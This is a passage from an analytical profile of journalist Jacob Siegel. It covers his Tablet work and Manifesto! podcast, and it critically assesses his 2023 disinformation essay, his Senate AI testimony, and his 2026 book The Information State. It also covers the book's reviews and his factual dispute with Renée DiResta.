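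The Tablet article made the allegations against the Women's March leaders much harder to ignore. Pulse Ghana's *The Heartbreak of the 2019 Women's March* (2019) cited it and said the allegations had followed the leaders for over a year but had recently reached a crisis point. Within weeks, the organization was promising its leaders education about antisemitism and adding Jewish women to its statement of principles. Some Jewish women said they would skip the January march, and Washington, New York and Philadelphia had rival events. The article contributed to all this, but nothing on record shows that it decided who sat on the board.

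### From Scroll editor to contributing editor

Siegel's titles after 2018 are harder to date than his arrival. Sublation Media, a left-wing publisher and podcast producer, introduced him as a senior editor in an undated episode. In 2026, Verdurin's page on Siegel listed him as a contributing editor, which is the best-supported current title. Magazines usually give that title to regular writers who don't help run the publication day to day, so Siegel may now be more of a columnist at Tablet than an editor.

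Siegel has also been called a staff writer, senior writer and special features editor. "Senior editor for news" seems more like a description of a senior editor who handled news than a formal title. Newhouse announced Siegel's job at The Scroll but is not known to have announced any of these other titles.

### *Manifesto!*

Siegel's longest-running project of these years is *Manifesto! A Podcast*, which he makes outside Tablet with Phil Klay, his friend from the veterans' writing workshop. The first episode came out on April 28, 2018, and the 89th on May 28, 2026. Klay says in Fairfield University's *Manifesto* that they had always argued about art and ideas, and wanted a reason to keep meeting as their lives got busier. Fairfield, where Klay teaches, sponsors the podcast and calls the two men lifelong friends, although they met in 2008.

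Most episodes of Klay and Siegel's *Manifesto!* pair a manifesto, or a similar essay, with a work of art. The hosts have paired the critic Clement Greenberg's essay on kitsch with a Taylor Swift song, and Leon Trotsky's writing on art with a Gogol story. They sometimes drop this format to discuss the news. In October 2023, after Hamas's attack on Israel, Klay questioned Siegel about the war for nearly two hours. Two days later, Klay released another episode, without Siegel, in which he talked to the poet Philip Metres about Gaza and the Palestinians.

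The episode closest to Siegel's work on disinformation came out in May 2023, the same year as his Tablet essay on the subject. Its manifesto was Poe's Law, an internet adage that readers can't tell a parody of extreme views from the real thing unless the author makes the joke obvious. The hosts and their guest, the writer Gurwinder Bhogal, also discussed his essay "The Best Cure for Fake News is Fake News". The work of art was Philip K. Dick's "Faith of Our Fathers", a story about a dictatorship that puts hallucinogens in the drinking water, so a man has to take a drug to see his ruler as he is.

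## How did Siegel come to write about disinformation and AI?

Siegel says the word "disinformation" drew him to the subject. The term ordinarily means false information spread to deceive, while specialists call an honest error misinformation. He told the Ralph Bunche Institute that in 2014 only a handful of people could have explained what disinformation meant in current politics, because it was a relic of the Cold War. A few years later the word was everywhere, and he wanted to know why. The result was the 13,000-word *A Guide to Understanding the Hoax of the Century*, which Tablet published on March 28, 2023.

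Henley suggested to Siegel that he had set out to report a censorship story and instead found a new political era. Siegel gives a similar account, saying he realized fairly quickly that censorship was only the crudest part of something that aspired to be "a mode of government". He describes this as the last stage of his thinking, but he had already written in the 2023 essay of "a new form of government and social organization". The book added a long history to that idea.

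Siegel's essay contributed an argument connecting facts that others had mostly uncovered. It relies heavily on what several journalists published after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and let them read its internal documents, along with lawsuits and public records.

### The argument of the essay

In 2014, Russia seized Crimea and ISIS captured Mosul. Siegel argues that American and NATO officials saw their enemies combining force with social media campaigns, a mixture called "hybrid warfare", and decided that governments had to control what people saw online. The decision about control is his inference, since he doesn't quote an official who reached that conclusion. He does quote an analyst who complained that "hybrid warfare" had come to cover almost everything Russia did.

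In January 2016 the State Department announced the Global Engagement Center, an office for countering ISIS propaganda led by Michael Lumpkin, a former Navy SEAL. That December, President Obama signed the Countering Foreign Propaganda and Disinformation Act, which Siegel calls the start of an "open-ended, offensive information war". Siegel presents the law as part of the reaction to Donald Trump, but the dates fit poorly, because a Republican and a Democratic senator had introduced the bill months before the election. Siegel has better evidence in Lumpkin's complaint that the Privacy Act of 1974 got in his way. Lumpkin said that online he could not tell a Tunisian in the United States from an American in Tunisia, a problem that would make it hard for his office to target only foreigners.

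Siegel next describes what he calls the counter-disinformation complex, an alliance of agencies, technology companies, researchers and nonprofits. The FBI opened a task force on foreign influence in 2017, and Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018. By 2020 officials were meeting technology companies every month to discuss election misinformation. Siegel's most useful document is a 2022 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. According to the report, CISA broadened its foreign influence task force in January 2021 to cover false and misleading information in general. This solidly supports his claim that work against foreign enemies spread to domestic speech.

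Finally, Siegel argues that the methods came from the war on terror. So did many of the people and Graphika, a company that had worked for the Defense Department against groups like ISIS before it monitored American posts about Covid and the 2020 election. A former White House official told him that people in counterterrorism have "no incentive to ever say that you're winning". Siegel also quotes "Data-Driven Defeat", his earlier essay on wartime databases. The shared staff and tools show how the methods spread, but the military used them to find people to kill or capture, while the platforms mostly labeled or removed posts. Siegel's phrase "martial law online" obscures that difference.

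Siegel is least reliable on scale and cause. He writes that, by a conservative estimate, "tens of millions" of people's true or lawful opinions were removed. He links to an April 2020 announcement in which Facebook said it had put warning labels on about 40 million Covid posts in one month, which is different from removing them.

He also writes that platforms suppressed the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop on the government's orders, based on a lie by former national security officials. Twitter and Facebook restricted the story on October 14, 2020, the day it appeared. The former officials didn't publish their letter until October 19, and Trump was president at the time. Siegel has a better case than this sequence suggests, because the FBI had the laptop and had been warning the companies to expect a leak of hacked material. But the essay rarely distinguishes between warnings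 that may influence a company and orders.

### Hamilton 68

The essay opens with Hamilton 68, a website that a Washington group called the Alliance for Securing Democracy launched in August 2017. Clint Watts, a former FBI officer who had studied ISIS's use of social media, came up with the idea. The site tracked several hundred Twitter accounts that its makers linked to Russian influence, and displayed the topics they promoted. Journalists then reported that Russia was pushing particular hashtags. The makers kept the list of accounts secret, so outsiders couldn't check it.

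Twitter had the data to reconstruct the list. According to the journalist Matt Taibbi, whom Siegel quotes, the company found that most of the accounts belonged to real people and most were American. Yoel Roth, its head of trust and safety, wrote that the site was labeling real people "Russian stooges without evidence or recourse", and in October 2017 he suggested exposing it. Emily Horne, a Twitter executive who had worked on Obama's National Security Council, advised caution about criticizing the Alliance publicly, and Twitter did not make its findings public.

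The Alliance replied that journalists had misdescribed the site. Its published explanation had said that the list included people who amplified Russian themes, perhaps unknowingly, without working for Russia. It said it had repeatedly told reporters that not every account was a bot. This is a decent answer to the charge that the makers invented Russian agents, but it doesn't answer Roth well. The list was secret and mixed Kremlin accounts with ordinary Americans, so readers couldn't tell from the site which of them were driving a hashtag.

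Siegel calls the site a hoax, which implies that its makers knew it was false. Roth's emails show that the method was bad and that Twitter knew it, but they don't show what Watts believed. Siegel concedes elsewhere in the essay that Watts and his colleagues "no doubt sincerely" held their beliefs.

He also overstates his case about 2016. He calls the claim that Russia hacked the election false and says the Mueller report concluded that Trump did not collude. The report found that Russian military intelligence stole and released Democratic emails, and that the evidence did not establish a conspiracy with Trump's campaign. Siegel himself reported Russia's likely role in the theft at the time. His argument is better supported when he cites a New York University study, which found that Russian trolls on Twitter had little influence on voters.

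### AI and the Senate

AI takes up a small part of the essay. Siegel reasons that the censorship of 2020 needed many workers and left a trail of evidence. AI programs could instead use what companies know about each person to adjust search results and feeds, so that people would never form forbidden opinions. He calls this "pre-censorship" and says that battles fought this way "will be harder to see".

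The reasoning is plausible, but his examples are weaker. One is Google's "prebunking" campaign in Germany, which tried to teach people to recognize manipulation before they encountered it. People can see such a campaign and ignore it. Two others are Defense Department contracts from 2020, worth $11.9 million and $10.9 million, for technology to detect large disinformation attacks automatically. He also reports that an official at the National Science Foundation was "building a set of use cases" for ChatGPT. He says the aim was to automate state propaganda, but that purpose doesn't appear in the words he quotes. The detection tools come closest to what he fears, since a program that can find a type of post can also help a platform hide it.

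Seven weeks after publication, the essay became Siegel's written testimony to the Senate. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023) lists five witnesses for the May 16 hearing and identifies Siegel as "Writer". Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican and a critic of government pressure on platforms, probably invited him, because the minority party usually chooses at least one witness.

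The other four worked on how agencies use AI in ordinary administration. Taka Ariga was chief data scientist at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, and Lynne Parker had run the White House's AI office. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, studied how agencies adopt the technology. Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho had sued his state over a formula that cut disabled people's Medicaid support. Like Siegel's testimony, Eppink's case concerned officials using an opaque calculation to control people's lives, but the people harmed in Idaho knew they had lost something and could go to court.

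### What courts and agencies did next

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to suppress speech. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June 2024 that they had no standing to seek an order against the administration, largely because they had not shown that particular officials, rather than the companies' own decisions, caused their harm. The court did not rule on whether the pressure was constitutional. A month earlier, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, it had unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech.

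The Missouri case went back to the lower courts and was settled in 2026. Siegel told the Ralph Bunche Institute that the settlement was a win for the plaintiffs. By then the Trump administration was defending the case, and it agreed with much of their complaint, so the settlement is weak evidence of how a court would have ruled.

The Global Engagement Center lost its funding in December 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed what remained of it the following April. But as Compact pointed out, The Guardian reported in March 2026 that Rubio had sent a cable telling embassies to campaign against foreign propaganda, work with military psychological operations staff and use Musk's platform, X. Siegel had argued that such tools don't stay with the party that builds them, and the cable is better evidence for this than much of what he cites.

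### *The Information State*

Henry Holt published *The Information State* in late March 2026. Siegel uses the title for a regime that rules "through control of digital code" (interview on *The Charlie Kirk Show*, reposted by Awesome Capital, 2026) rather than by consent or formal law. The book traces this regime through three periods in which new technology coincided with a foreign war.

The first is Woodrow Wilson's presidency. Progressives of the time thought industrial society had become too complicated for voters to manage, and Wilson's wartime propaganda office gave experts a way to supply the public with opinions the experts considered right. The second is Vietnam, where officials believed that enough data would win the war. The Washington Examiner's *The decline and fall of the information state (for now)* quotes Siegel's conclusion that the surveillance system there "grew inordinately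 larger and more powerful" because it failed.

The third period starts with the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Pentagon proposed a program called Total Information Awareness, which would have pooled bank transactions, library records and face scans from around the world to predict terrorism. The government closed the program after a public outcry, but Siegel says its work moved to other agencies and private companies. He argues that Obama then tied this surveillance system to the Democratic Party and Silicon Valley, and at the end of his presidency used it to build the counter-disinformation complex in response to Trump's rise.

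The history draws on an idea from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who used "technique" to mean the drive to make everything as efficient as possible, whether with a machine or a bureaucracy. Siegel told the Ralph Bunche Institute that information is ideal for this purpose because it is easier to organize than physical things.

The chapters on recent years stay close to the essay, sometimes nearly word for word. Both describe a "sprawling leviathan with tentacles" aimed at eradicating human error. In the 2023 essay the system was still growing, but in the book it has failed and, as a result, the Biden administration has lost "its tether to a shared reality", a phrase Compact quotes. Siegel says Trump demolished the system's main offices but left most of the technology in place.

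His view of AI has changed more. In the essay, he treated AI as a better tool for the same officials. In 2026 he told the Ralph Bunche Institute that AI doesn't need a class of experts. He expects it to be winner-take-all and to create "Pharaonic power", held by a ruler rather than a priesthood. He also expects it to make politics less rational and more like religion. On Other Life he discussed how intimate AI may become, influencing people one at a time. These are predictions, and he offers little evidence that one winner will emerge.

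Siegel raised a more concrete worry in *Censorship, Power, And The Internet* (2026), a January podcast from the Center for Demographics and Policy. He said AI can imitate many different voices and aim each at a different audience. If people can't tell whether they are arguing with a person or a bot, they have less reason to argue at all, and free speech loses its value. In 2023 he had feared that AI would quietly remove speech, but by 2026 he feared that it would bury speech in noise without any need for a censor.

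This is also why he says that fighting censorship is not enough. He grants that X censors less than Twitter did, but calls social media a "global schizophrenia machine" and wants to see its monopolies "brought to heel". The remedies he discussed on Hidden Forces were antitrust action, private ownership of data and the prosecution of foreign disinformation campaigns. He had already described the first two in the essay as the path Democrats rejected after 2016. They fit his diagnosis, since a company that doesn't own people's data has less to manipulate them with. The third is harder to reconcile with it, because somebody in government would have to decide what counts as foreign disinformation, and he says in the essay that officials could never do that reliably. A prosecutor would at least have to prove it in court, though.

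### Reviews

Conservative reviewers loved the book. The Washington Examiner called it a contender for book of the decade, and First Things' *The Enemy Within* ranked it among the most important of the century. First Things still had a serious objection, that Siegel never decides whether technology made the information state inevitable or a particular elite chose it. Compact raised a similar problem, that "information state" sometimes means the alliance that Trump broke up and sometimes any government that operates in a digital age. Under the second meaning, closing a few offices changes very little.

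Publishers Weekly called the book "hit-or-miss". It found Siegel clear-eyed about the danger of state repression but too reliant on "insinuation and analogy", and noted that he leaves out people on the left whom platforms removed for pro-Palestinian views. The charge of insinuation also applies to the essay, where Siegel treats a Pentagon contractor's connection to Stanford, which ended in the 1970s, as relevant because a Stanford center later monitored the 2020 election.

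### The dispute with Renée DiResta

That center, the Stanford Internet Observatory, led the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers who tracked false claims about voting in 2020 and reported some of them to platforms. Renée DiResta worked on the project and is one of the book's villains. In *Corrections Are Censorship*, she accuses Siegel of misleading readers about what the project did.

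DiResta's main complaint is about the book's statement that the partnership reported "classifying 21,897,364 tweets on 'tickets' as unique 'misinformation incidents'". This comes just after a description of staff working nearly around the clock and sending takedown requests that platforms answered within an hour. She says the tweets came from a dataset researchers assembled after the election to study the most popular rumors. During the election, the partnership flagged about 4,800 links, 2,890 of them tweets. Platforms took no action on 65 percent of the links, labeled about 25 percent and removed about 10 percent, or fewer than 500. She says she explained this to Siegel in person before publication.

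According to DiResta, Siegel defends himself by saying that he never wrote that the partnership had flagged or censored 22 million tweets, and that he was quoting its own report. His sentence doesn't quite say that, but sympathetic readers took it that way. The Washington Free Beacon's *Tyranny Through Technology*, which praised the book as "unimpeachably sourced", originally said the partnership had sent platforms almost 22 million "takedown requests". The Free Beacon corrected this after DiResta wrote to it. DiResta is right on this point, because Siegel left out the smaller figures, and without them his description of the partnership as perhaps the largest censorship initiative in existence looks much stronger than it is.

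The essay says the researchers also pushed platforms to adopt stricter rules, citing Mike Benz, a former State Department official who runs a group critical of online censorship. This is a better argument for the partnership's importance, since a rule can affect far more posts than a list of links, and her figures don't address it.

Another complaint concerns Benz. In *Who's Censoring Whom?* (2026), a letter to the editor of the Washington Free Beacon, DiResta says Benz spent only about two months at the department and was the first to spread the misleading interpretation of the 22 million. She says one source looks like several because Siegel cites Taibbi, who cites Benz, and Siegel also cites a House subcommittee that relied on both men. The essay does name Benz or his group as a source in at least four of its thirteen parts. DiResta also says the essay called him a "whistleblower", but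 the version in the Senate's files calls him a former official.

DiResta lists smaller errors too. The book describes the partnership as "led by Renée DiResta", but Alex Stamos led it, as Siegel's essay had correctly said, and she was on maternity leave for its first six weeks. Siegel has replied that she was a leader of it, which she accepts. The book also puts Meghan Markle on a commission on "information disorder" that Prince Harry joined without her. That mistake comes from the essay, which said they both joined. In her letter, DiResta says other dates and jobs are also wrong, but she gives no examples.

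The Baffler, a left-wing magazine, published a generally positive review of Siegel's book on March 24 and took it down within a day. Siegel wrote in The Free Press that "reviews of my book are being censored", and said on X that the removal was apparently at DiResta's request. DiResta had asked for a correction. In *I Was Falsely Accused of "Censorship" in The Free Press*, she says that the reviewer himself requested the removal and that she sent the editors his email saying so. She also says that Siegel gave her 102 minutes to answer his questions, and that an editor told her Siegel's email to her had been the fact-check.

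Techdirt's *Jacob Siegel's Error-Filled Book On 'Censorship' Got Fact-Checked. He's Calling It Censorship* (2026) took DiResta's side. Its figures come from her, so it doesn't confirm them independently, but they aren't needed for its main point, which is that the word "censorship" becomes meaningless if it includes asking for a correction. Siegel had some reason for suspicion when a favorable review disappeared overnight, and The Baffler would have served readers better by correcting the review. But he publicly accused DiResta before establishing who had asked for the removal.

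The Free Press later added a sentence saying she had requested only a correction, and it published her letter. She wrote that, as of April 14, it had not updated Siegel's article to say that the reviewer had withdrawn his review.
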